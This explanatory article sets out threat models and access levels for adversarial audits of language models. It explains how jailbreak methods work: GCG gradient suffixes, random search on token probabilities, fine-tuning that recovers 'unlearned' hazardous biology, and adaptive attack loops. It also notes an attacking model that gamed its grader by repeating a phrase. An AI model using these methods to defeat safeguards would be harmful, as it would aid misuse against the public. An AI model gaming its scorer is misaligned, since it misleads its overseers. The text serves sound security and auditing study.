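# Threat models and resource assumptions for adversarial auditing of AI models

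## What an adversarial audit tests and what its threat model must state

In an adversarial audit, an auditor attacks an AI model, or the protections around it, to find where they fail. Attacking a model this way is also called red-teaming. Auditors often come from outside the company that built the model, and the public tends to see their result as one short statement, such as "testers found no jailbreak" (a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it should refuse). That statement means little unless the reader knows who the testers were, what they had access to and how long they tried.

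Before Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, company staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government nevertheless placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and the company suspended it for all users because it could not check nationalities in real time. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

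These findings are consistent, because the testers had reported on broad methods and Anthropic classed Amazon's method as an edge case. The Decoder reported that every model investigators tried afterwards, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration, which leaves open whether Amazon's method mattered. To judge any of this, one has to say which attacker the safeguards are supposed to stop, and a threat model is a written statement of that attacker.

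### The basic terms

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that will discuss any novel on its shelves but must never give away an ending. If the library hires someone to spend a week trying to get the chatbot to reveal endings, it is commissioning an adversarial audit.

The safeguards are the measures that keep a model from revealing what it should withhold, such as refusal training, filters on questions and answers, log monitoring, and the ability to close accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* groups them by function. System safeguards work against people who already have access, access safeguards keep people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses), access controls, safety training and offline monitoring.

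A reader has jailbroken the chatbot if it refuses to say how a mystery ends but names the murderer when asked to write the opening recap of an imaginary sequel. The jailbreak is universal if the same request works for most novels in the building. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, distinguishes a one-off bad answer from a method that a user can apply repeatedly through a long harmful process. Definitions differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain of misuse, while Anthropic's statement about Fable 5 used the phrase "a wide range" and gave no number. Two audits can therefore both report zero universal jailbreaks while using different definitions.

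In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material that an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. For example, a user asks a chatbot to summarise a page of book reviews, and the page contains a hidden line telling the chatbot to recommend one publisher's titles. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security research survey), Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024) complain that writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. They call the planted kind indirect injection and also recognise a direct kind, which the user types in.

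Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of forbidden requests, on which an attack succeeds. Suppose the library's auditor tries ten wordings on each of 100 novels, and 60 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 novels. The ASR is 6% if counted by attempt and 30% if counted by novel. If the recap trick works on 20 novels and a translation trick works on 20 others, each has an ASR of 20%, but an attacker who knows both succeeds on 40% of the novels. For image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommended taking the best attack on each image before averaging.

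### The parts of a threat model

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a threat model normally covers the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a developer says only "our model is secure", anyone who can alter the model's weights (its learned numbers) can refute the claim. If the developer may respond to each successful attack by saying the claim didn't cover that kind of attacker, no experiment can refute it. For a language model, it helps to split "capabilities" into access, methods and budget, and to define success separately.

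A threat model states the attacker's goal first because it determines what the auditor looks for. An attacker may want one forbidden answer, reliable help throughout a long project, or control of someone else's agent. The AI Security Institute advises developers to turn each usage policy into a requirement for the safeguards, and to list the threat actors and assumptions with each requirement.

Access is what the attacker can use, from a chat window to the model's weights. The threat model must describe access for a particular deployment, because a company may sell one model with different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends a separate report for each major configuration.

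The threat model should specify what the attacker knows about the defence separately from what they can access, including whether they know that a defence exists, how it was built, and its exact parameters. An attacker with only a chat window may have read a full description of the filter behind it, while one who holds the weights may not know that the hosted version has a filter.

A threat model must also state which methods attackers may use. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, gives a compact example. Its black-box attackers see only inputs and outputs, but may revise their prompts after each response and practise on substitute models. Its white-box attackers can also use the target's parameters and gradients (the directions in which small changes to an input most change a chosen output). The review excludes attackers who hold the training data, who fine-tune the model (train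 it further), or who write the beginning of its answer for it. Stating these exclusions should keep readers from mistaking its results for evidence about fine-tuning. Image researchers could set a numerical limit, for example that no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that jailbreak research has no such meaningful bound, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever input produced it.

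Researchers disagree about how to treat the attacker's budget, which is the queries, computing, expert hours or money the attacker may spend. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes computational effort in its definition of capability. Athalye and colleagues thought it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing artificially, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. Their argument is convincing when the attacker has the model on their own machine, but less so for a hosted service, where a monitor checks every query and any query may get the attacker's account closed. In either case, the report should state the auditor's own budget, because every auditor stops searching at some point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the lowest level of assurance typically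 takes a few weeks and the next takes months at least.

Last, the threat model must state what counts as success. Automated graders often score any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless, and a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text can count as a success without giving the attacker anything new, as Rando and colleagues note. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks measures success against what the attacker already has. In one hypothetical case, a jailbroken model finds the software flaw Log4Shell. In December 2021, with no other tool able to find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same output scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

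### Two attackers compared

Filled in for two invented attackers, the parts look like this.

| Part | Novice using a public chatbot | Funded team holding a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help with one harmful task they cannot do alone | Dependable help across a whole project |
| Access | Text in and text out, through an account the developer can close | Weights, internal activations and gradients |
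| Knowledge of the defence | What news sites and forums report | The model's architecture and published safety methods, plus whatever the team learns by inspection |
| Methods | Rephrasing, and copying tricks from the web | Gradient-guided search, fine-tuning, cutting out parts of the network, and all the novice's methods |
| Budget | A few evenings and a subscription | Months of specialists' time and the team's own computers |
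| Success | A correct answer that a beginner can follow | Output that saves experts time, however many failed tries came before |

An audit designed around the novice gives almost no evidence about attacks by the team. Filters, monitoring and account controls run on the developer's servers, so they do not protect a copy of the weights held elsewhere. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the team can try to remove that by training the model further. In image research, an attacker who could retrain the model was not worth studying, because they could simply make the classifier inaccurate. An attacker who retrains a language model wants information from it and need not preserve its general abilities, which is why Rando and colleagues count fine-tuning among the stronger attacks that researchers now have to consider.

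"Novice" also needs a qualifier. Anthropic's draft scale distinguishes expertise in hacking from expertise in manipulating language models. Some people have a lot of one and none of the other, so auditors who recruit "non-experts" should state which kind the recruits lack.

### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one leaves open

One attack that works proves that a weakness exists. No number of failed attacks proves the opposite, because the developer's claim covers every attack that the threat model allows and the auditor has tried only some of them. Write $A$ for the set of allowed attacks, $T$ for those the auditor tried, and $s(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$. Then

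$$\max_{a \in T} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a).$$

An audit measures the worst failure it found, but the developer wants to know the worst failure that exists. Further searching can raise the audit's figure but never lower it, and the gap between the two can't be determined from the audit's result alone. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

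Even so, a capable attacker's failure to break a system is much stronger evidence of robustness than ordinary testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials have a chance of $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}$, just under 0.1%, of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly pass them all. A strong attacker searches for the conditions that make the system fail instead of sampling at random, so finding nothing after a thorough search is real evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the quality of the search, so the search needs to be described in detail.

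The threat model also limits which attacks count against a claim. If a defence is said to withstand image changes up to a certain size, a larger change that fools it may be useful to know about but does not disprove the claim. Similarly, a narrow bypass of Fable 5 did not refute the report that testers had found no universal bypass, though it did show how much the report had left out.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

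Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except the key, a short piece of information that the users can change at will. This principle dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The telegraph had created a need for ciphers that armies could use in the field, where the enemy could capture a codebook. Kerckhoffs therefore required that the cipher system not depend on secrecy and that its capture cause no trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

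Engineers adopted the principle for practical reasons. Replacing a leaked key is easier than replacing a leaked design, which requires rebuilding every device that uses it. An open design also lets friendly outsiders find its faults.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning by assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They allow the defender a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. Fresh random numbers drawn for each query meet both conditions. A single fixed set of random numbers added to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. It is doubtful whether a filter's blocking rule meets the second condition, since anyone who can send queries can learn part of the rule by noting which ones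 it stops.

A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one who knows less. The reverse does not hold, as researchers on image classifiers learned over several years.

### How defences for image classifiers failed

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labels wrongly because of changes so small that a person hardly notices them. By 2017 researchers were publishing detectors for such images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of them against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. Grosse and colleagues had built one of these detectors by retraining a handwritten-digit classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew its parameters succeeded every time and had to distort the images only about 10%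 more than on the undefended network. A third attacker knew the method but not the parameters. This attacker trained a substitute on separate data and attacked that, and 98% of the resulting images also fooled the real system.

Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to another detector in the same study failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images. They found that the way they had written the search's objective was making it stall, changed their approach, and evaded this detector too. An auditor whose budget ran out after the first attempt would have reported that the defence was fairly good.

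The following year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, so that a search following it would miss damaging images that still existed. The attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers' best attack had left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they had dismissed a stronger attack, over more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced accuracy to zero. The other two defences held up to their developers' claims. Both trained the classifier on attacked images, and the better one kept 47% accuracy under attack.

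After that, researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and almost all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, every one they tried, using only techniques already in the literature. Many of the researchers who proposed these defences had reused an attack that was adaptive against an earlier defence without refitting it to their own. They had stated the right threat model but had not searched hard enough for attacks within it.

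All of this happened on problems with a clear goal and a numerical limit on the attacker, and testers usually had full access to the model. Auditors of commercial language models often have none of these. Rando and colleagues expect evaluations of such models to be even harder to get right.

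## Levels of access: queries, probabilities, gradients, weights and developer records

An auditor of a commercial language model may have anything from a text box to a full copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) divides this range into levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities that the model calculates for each word, and white-box access covers the whole model. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to the developer's records (code, training data, documentation and internal test results), which an auditor can have with or without white-box access.

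Researchers define white-box and grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box unless the auditor can also choose what the training optimises for. If an audit report describes access only as "grey-box", readers have to guess what the auditor could do, so a list of permissions is more useful.

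### Queries

With queries alone, an auditor can run a standard set of test questions, write jailbreaks by hand, have a program vary them, or try attacks developed on another model. The result depends heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks of. Language models read text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, so an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them. Casper and colleagues cite work in which black-box testing proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in training), because typical test sets don't contain the inputs that set them off.

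An auditor who can only send queries also has trouble telling the parts of a system apart. If the library's chatbot won't reveal an ending, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may not know how the book ends. The auditor may get much the same message in each case. A developer can help without revealing the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues list several such permissions under black-box access: a "helpful-only" version of the model that has had no refusal training, a switch that turns the filters off, the model's written reasoning, and earlier versions saved during training. An auditor with the helpful-only version can find out whether the chatbot knows the endings, and then test one safeguard at a time. Two audits can therefore both count as black-box even if one team had all these permissions and the other had only an ordinary customer account.

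### Token probabilities

At each point in its answer, a language model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one. A chat window shows only the chosen token, but some developers' programming interfaces (APIs) also return probabilities.

Auditors can use token probabilities to measure rare behaviour. Suppose the chatbot begins its answer with the murderer's name once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who asks 1,000 times has just under a 10% chance of seeing it. One who can read the probability of that first word needs only one query, if the API reports probabilities for such unlikely tokens. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the reduced need for repeated sampling as one reason evaluators need probabilities.

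Probabilities can also guide an attack. A refusal alone doesn't show the attacker whether the latest wording came closer to working than the one before. If the attacker can see that the probability of a compliant first word rose from 0.01% to 0.03%, they know to keep the change, even though the model still refused.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first posted in 2024) describes a random search built on this idea. The attack puts the harmful request into a hand-written template and adds a 25-token suffix. At each step, it randomly changes a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and keeps the change if it makes a word such as "Sure" more likely to open the reply. The search runs for up to 10,000 steps, with restarts if needed, and uses no gradients.

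They tested the attack on models including Meta's open model Llama-2-Chat-7B, using 50 harmful requests for each. GPT-4 scored the answers, and only its top score counted as a success. On the Llama model, the template alone succeeded on none of the requests, and the template with random search succeeded on about half. When they started the search for each hard request from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one, the attack succeeded on all 50.

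The provider decides what an API returns and can change it. Anthropic's Claude models did not return probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on them. They succeeded with other attacks, one of which relied on a feature that let users write the start of the model's answer. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models depended on a setting that shifted token probabilities, and both stopped working when OpenAI changed what the setting did. An audit report should therefore record which features the API had on the day of the test.

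### Gradients

A random search wastes most of its tries, but an attacker who can compute gradients can use them to pick out the changes worth trying. The best-known early example is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG searches for a suffix to add to the user's unchanged request.

The attacker begins by choosing a loss, a number that falls as the model moves toward a target response. For the library's chatbot the target $y$ might be the opening "Sure, here is how the novel ends". If $x$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, the loss is

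$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

The loss is 6.9 when the model gives that opening a probability of 0.1%, and 0.7 when the probability is 50%. Zou and colleagues aimed only at the opening because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. They had the target restate the request because, if it were just "Sure", the search might find a suffix that gets the model to ignore the question and tell a joke.

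Next comes the choice of which tokens to change. With 20 positions in the suffix and 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are about 640,000 ways to swap a single token, too many to test at every step. So the attacker estimates them all at once. Write the token at position $i$ as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in the slot for the current token and 0 everywhere else. One backward pass through the model (a calculation that runs from the loss back to the input) produces the gradient $g_i$, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Replacing the current token $x_i$ with another token $v$ should then change the loss by roughly

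$$\Delta L \approx g_i[v] - g_i[x_i].$$

The second term is the same for every candidate at that position, so the attacker can rank candidates by the first. GCG keeps the best 256 at each position, giving a shortlist of 5,120 swaps. It then draws 512 of these at random, runs each altered prompt through the model to get its true loss, and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues repeated this for 500 steps, which required 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations for a suffix of about 20 tokens, on top of the gradient calculations.

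GCG has to test its candidates because text is made of discrete tokens. A gradient estimates how the loss changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. An attacker working on an image can brighten a pixel very slightly, recompute the gradient and brighten it again. In text, every swap is a jump to a different token, and over that distance the loss may not follow the gradient's linear estimate. The estimate can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign, so it is only good enough for making a shortlist.

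Earlier attempts to automate this had little success. Zou and colleagues tested two older methods that search in a continuous space and then convert the result back into tokens. Neither got Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to produce any of 100 harmful strings. AutoPrompt, an older method that uses gradients to rank token swaps like GCG, produced 25. AutoPrompt chooses one position before each step, whereas GCG considers swaps at all 20. GCG produced 88 of the strings with the same number of evaluations per step.

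The suffixes also worked on models whose internals the attackers had never seen. Zou and colleagues optimised them on open models and then tested them on commercial ones with 388 harmful requests. They succeeded on 86.6% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2, counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked. Too much optimisation could make a suffix transfer less well, because it began to fit the open models' quirks. These models are long out of date, but an attacker who has only chat access to a target can still do the gradient work on another model. A failed gradient search is weak evidence of robustness by itself, as the image defences showed.

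### Weights and activations

An auditor who holds the weights can change the model directly instead of searching for inputs that make it fail. One way is to alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. Activations are continuous, so the auditor can follow the gradient in small steps, as with the pixels of an image. Casper and colleagues add that some failures are easier to find in the activations, because concepts such as deception may have a simpler form inside the model than in any particular wording.

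Fine-tuning goes further and changes the weights. It can bring back knowledge that refusal training had only hidden.

Access to activations also lets an auditor look for evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only check whether the model's answers pander, but one with access to activations can train a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user said they were liberal or conservative. If no such classifier succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, and that is better evidence than any number of harmless answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are still imperfect.

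Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much these extra powers matter. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another open model from Meta. The knowledge they targeted was biology with dangerous uses. They kept eight versions from each method, added one public model, and attacked all 65 with five input attacks and six kinds of tampering. They judged each attack by how much it raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of the targeted knowledge, where guessing gives about 25%. Each attack had to work for any question, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge and not a trick that forced one particular answer.

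The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
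| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An auditor limited to input attacks would have judged representation rerouting almost completely successful, because the best of those attacks recovered only two percentage points, while tampering recovered 40. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it also badly damaged the model, cutting its conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12.

A sceptic could object that fine-tuning on biology papers simply taught the model biology again. One of the experiments makes that hard to believe. A single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Nobody learns a field from that, so the knowledge must have been there already. (Che and colleagues write that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, though their own list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50.)

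### Does tampering predict attacks that nobody has seen?

Most hosted models don't let the public alter their weights, so the results above matter for them only if tampering also reveals something about attacks through the input. Che and colleagues wanted to know whether auditors could use tampering to anticipate input attacks that don't exist yet. Because nobody can test that directly, they used their five input attacks as stand-ins and added a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only team members affiliated with the institute could see.

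The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the institute's attack on 60. Fine-tuning can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of the worst an input attack might do, though the estimate was too low for five models. It is also often far too high, as with representation rerouting (66% versus 28%).

Gentler tampering was more informative about which models were vulnerable to input attacks. The effects of deleting the least important weights, or of fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, correlated with the success of input attacks, including the institute's. When Che and colleagues used some attacks to predict the worst result from an input attack, adding tampering attacks to the predictors raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The variance explained rose from about 59% to 69%, a useful but modest gain.

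Even this finding calls for caution, because all 65 models descend from one rather small model and most are successive snapshots of the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. Success at tampering also predicted little about scores on a different biology test from the institute. The team attacked nine other models trained to refuse or comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the input attacks, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation. It is not known whether the pattern holds for today's largest models, which sit behind separate filters.

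### Developer records

The developer's records explain how a model was made, which the weights alone don't. They help an auditor decide what to test; for example, an auditor who can read the internal red-teaming results can test what the internal team didn't. The records also save work, because the developer already has a good fine-tuning setup, which Casper and colleagues point out can take weeks or months to get right.

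Developer records also give an auditor the knowledge of the defence that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes an attacker has. Charnock and colleagues grade how much a developer might disclose. At the low end, the auditor gets a list of the safeguards. In the middle, the auditor gets the filters' design, thresholds and measured error rates. At the high end, the auditor can test the filters separately from the model and see the prompts the developer used for safety training.

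Knowing what is in the training data can change how an auditor interprets a result. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The drawing is less impressive given that people post TikZ drawings of animals online, and the model may have learned from them. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a model can explain a dangerous procedure needs the training data to know whether the model derived the procedure or reproduced it from a page in that data.

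Version numbers also matter, because a developer could give auditors a cautious version of a model and sell customers one that complies with more requests. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders check that the audited and sold versions match without learning anything about the model's design.

All of this depends on the records being true. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) warn in *Fade to grey* that every fact an auditor takes from the developer gives the developer another chance to manipulate the audit, so somebody must be able to verify what the developer discloses. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This assurance was of some use, but METR could not check it.

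### Should auditors have more access than attackers?

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than chat access, even for a model that the company will offer only through a chat window. Che and colleagues support extra access with an analogy from engineering, where builders design a structure to carry several times the load they expect because their expectations may be wrong. The case for extra access rests on time, the chance that the weights leak, and future attacks.

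Attackers can work on a model for years, but auditors can't. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Deep access might make up for some of that difference. Casper and colleagues argue that many black-box attacks are slower versions of white-box ones, since they use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that white-box access provides at once. In experiments by Che and colleagues, GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes (single runs of the model) to build an attack, while fine-tuning needed 16 or fewer, plus as many backward passes. That gap is very large, though the comparison is rough because passes take different amounts of compute.

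Gradient access is less certain to save an auditor effort than fine-tuning access. Andriushchenko and colleagues got all 50 requests past Llama-2-Chat-7B with a template and a random search, whereas earlier researchers had reached 54% on the same model with GCG, which uses gradients. The two attacks had different budgets, and the template took considerable manual work. Still, an auditor with a week shouldn't assume that a gradient-based attack is the best use of the time.

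The case for giving auditors access to a model's weights is stronger when the weights are open or have leaked, because attackers can then modify the model, and an audit through a chat window doesn't test for that. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of red-teaming for Llama 2 and Llama 3 mention no tampering attacks, although Meta released the weights of both. Meta either didn't test such attacks or didn't report the tests. The case is also stronger for a hosted model that customers may fine-tune. For a model that stays on the developer's servers and offers no fine-tuning, it depends on how likely somebody is to steal the weights.

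The evidence about future attacks comes from the transfer of GCG suffixes to commercial models and the correlations that Che and colleagues found. Both suggest that weaknesses found with access to a model's internals often have some counterpart that can be exploited without that access, though neither shows that they always do.

### Three replies

Le Merrer and Tredan reply to Casper and colleagues that an auditor of somebody else's system finds the black-box setting "more a constraint than a choice". Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess. OpenAI has agreed to host outside assessors, but the agreement lets it withhold information from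 one of them on grounds of security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls access to internals and records "currently highly limited".

This is true, but it concerns what access auditors can get, not what would make a good audit. An auditor with poor access can still say so in the report, as Casper and colleagues ask. Le Merrer and Tredan make a better point, that white-box methods lose generality. A black-box test runs on any model, while a white-box method may need refitting to each new one, and companies replace their models quickly. Le Merrer and Tredan's worry about manipulation matters more when an adversarial audit finds nothing, because readers then have to trust that the developer gave the auditor honest information. If the auditor uses that information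 to find a jailbreak, anyone with the right access can run the jailbreak and see that it works.

The second reply is that deeper access creates security risks. An auditor who sees enough token probabilities can work out the width of a model's internal layers, which companies treat as a trade secret. Activations and gradients reveal more, and Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering parameters from them. A helpful-only model and an auditor's notes on which attacks worked would both be dangerous in the wrong hands. Developers also have self-interested reasons to refuse, since a deeper audit may expose flaws that embarrass them or create legal liability. But the risk of leaks is real and grows with each person who has access.

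The third reply is that users of the public service may be unable to trigger a white-box failure. They can't rewrite the model's activations. Fine-tuning may uncover knowledge that no prompt would bring out, and even if a prompt could, a filter might block the answer. Che and colleagues concede that tampering and input attacks may work through different mechanisms. Tampering succeeded against every model in their study, so a developer who withdrew models on that basis would have to withdraw all of them.

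This last reply seems right but incomplete, and it affects good and bad results differently. A model that resists tampering very likely resists weaker attacks too, much as under Kerckhoffs's principle, so a good result carries over to the public service. A bad result may not, so the auditor has to look for an input that produces the same failure through the public service with all the filters on, and report the results for each kind of access separately. If the search fails, the tampering result is still a reason to guard the weights closely and to keep looking.

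### Protecting the model during a deep audit

Much of the security problem comes from giving auditors a copy of the model, which an audit doesn't require. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors send their analysis to the developer's servers and get back results but can't copy the weights. In one version, the auditor first writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real model.

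Such an interface is difficult to design because it isn't always obvious which parts are sensitive. Casper and colleagues say that sharing a small subset of the weights probably does little harm, but that sharing the products of weights and activations could allow somebody to reconstruct parameters. They think a developer should be able to contest a particular request, with some process for settling the dispute.

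Auditors can also work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and Casper and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which auditors use secure rooms at AI companies. Anthropic has moved in this direction by giving six METR researchers company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Contracts can cover some of the remaining risk, and financial auditors already work under confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

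These measures protect the developer, but Bucknall and colleagues argue that auditors need protection too. A developer that hosts the audit can record every query and then train the model to pass the test. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and behaved differently during it. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it generally knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. In an adversarial audit, for example, the developer could block the 40 jailbreaks that the auditor tried, while the method behind them still works with new wording.

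Hardware may let developers and auditors keep their secrets from each other. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that the machine's owner can't look into, and it can issue cryptographic proof of which code it ran. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a design in which the developer loads the model into an enclave and the auditor loads the tests. The enclave runs the tests on the model and publishes signed results with digital fingerprints of the model and the code. This keeps the tests hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the auditor, and customers can check that they are using the model that was audited. According to *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), newer chips make this more practical because the protected area can now cover everything a language model does while producing an answer.

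An attacker can sometimes infer what is happening inside an enclave from its timing or power use. An early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss could only run benchmarks, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. *Attestable Audits* also focuses on benchmarks, which suit an enclave because the auditor can write the whole test in advance. An auditor searching for jailbreaks has to look at each failure before deciding what to try next, so a supervised room at the developer's offices is currently more practical for that work.

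## Adaptive attacks: fitting the search to the defence

The tester fixes a static attack in advance, for example by using a file of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. Researchers on image classifiers had learned to use adaptive attacks, which are fitted to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that most researchers on language models went back to static attacks, or ran a general-purpose search such as GCG with little compute and without refitting it. They attacked 12 recent defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

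### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them by trying them on the target, selects the promising ones, and uses the results to update how they propose the next batch. A tester with a static set of inputs does only the first two steps, and does them once. Someone attacking the library's chatbot might write five requests for an ending and notice that the one about a stage adaptation got half an answer. They would then drop the other four and write the next five about theatre.

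GCG uses the gradient to propose candidates and the loss to score them. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so they used GCG against only one defence.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model writes the candidates. It gets five rounds against the defended system and receives the response and a score after each. Training then adjusts its weights so that it writes more candidates like those that scored well. Nasr and colleagues ran 32 such sessions for each test case.

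Evolutionary search improves a pool of candidate attacks without changing the attacking model's weights. At each step, the program picks a few past attempts, some from the best so far and some at random, and shows them to a language model with their results. The model then writes new variants. The program also keeps the best candidate of each general type (grouped by length, for example) so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

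Scoring attempts is the hard part of this search, because a refusal doesn't show how close an attempt came. The random search on Llama used token probabilities to get around this. Nasr and colleagues had another model read the target's response and grade the attempt from 1 to 10, which works even when the attacker sees only text. An attacker can exploit a bad score, though. Against one defence, the trained attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score but gave no evidence about the defence. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

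People go through the same loop with their own judgement in place of the grader. Nasr and colleagues recruited them through an online competition.

### Twelve defences

The study allowed for three levels of access: full access to weights and gradients, outputs with probabilities, and outputs alone. The team set a generous computing budget because it aimed to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to succeed and followed the test procedure used by the defence's developers, with some extra benchmarks.

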